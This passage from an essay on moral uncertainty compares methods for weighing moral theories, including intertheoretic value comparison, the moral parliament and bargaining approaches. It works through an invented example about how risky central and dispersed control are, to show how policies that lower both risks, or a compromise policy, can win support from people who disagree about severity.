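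0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.2,

so the tyranny is about four times as bad. If she counts the tyranny as 1 instead, the attack's severity is

0.6 × 2.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.7,

so the attack is worse. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations. Setting the attack at 1 assumes that both theories consider it equally bad, setting the tyranny at 1 assumes that they agree about the tyranny, and she has no evidence for either assumption.

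The objection is weaker when theories have something in common. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney looks for groups of theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison. For example, one view might count only welfare, and another might also count the loss of freedom as 2 further points per subject per year. Both give a WELLBY the same value, so their estimates can be averaged. The tyranny's severity is 50 billion WELLBYs on the first view and 150 billion on the second. With 60 percent confidence in the first and 40 percent in the second, the average is 90 billion, less than the attack's 140 billion.

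That method cannot compare welfare with Nozick's rights, which forbid some acts but include no measure of how wrong each one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Ted Lockhart's proposal to treat the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large under every theory. But then adding an option that nobody would choose can change how much weight a theory gets. Because several ways of comparing theories are reasonable, MacAskill warns against arguing directly from moral uncertainty to conclusions about what to do.

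Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament instead, as a kind of metaphor. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Newberry and Ord favour a rule under which an option with 40 percent of the votes has a 40 percent chance of winning. Because the minority could win, the majority has a reason to seek a compromise. Delegates who put welfare first might accept strict limits on emergency powers in return for controls on the sale of genetic material. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) develop the idea using the mathematics of bargaining in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

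A moral parliament, whose delegates represent different moral theories, doesn't need to put those theories on a common scale. But if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, the parliament is dangerous when one option is permanent. If a tenth of the delegates follow Hobbes and propose an irremovable ruler in ten separate votes, they have a 65 percent chance of winning at least once, which is all they need. The other delegates would have to rule out that motion in advance or negotiate its withdrawal.

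### Policies that lower both risks

Preferring a policy that makes both disasters less likely doesn't require a severity ratio. In the invented example, suppose better vaccines and air filters cut the risk of an attack under dispersed control from 20 to 5 percent, the same as under central control. Dispersed control would then be as safe against attacks and safer against tyranny, so even someone who fears attacks most would have no reason to prefer central control. If instead independent courts and inspectors cut the risk of tyranny under central control from 2 to 0.5 percent, the same as under dispersed control, central control would be the better choice however bad tyranny is.

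Few real policies will do that well, and both kinds of precaution cost money that supporters of the different theories might want to spend differently. A compromise can still have the lowest expected loss over a wide range of views about how much worse tyranny is than an attack. Suppose the government licenses many organisations instead of a few and lets outside inspectors check them, which leaves a 1 percent chance of tyranny and an 8 percent chance of an attack. This policy has a higher chance of an attack than central control and a higher chance of tyranny than dispersed control. But it has the lowest expected loss of the three whenever tyranny is between 3 and 24 times as bad as an attack, so people who disagree about severity by a factor of eight could all vote for it.
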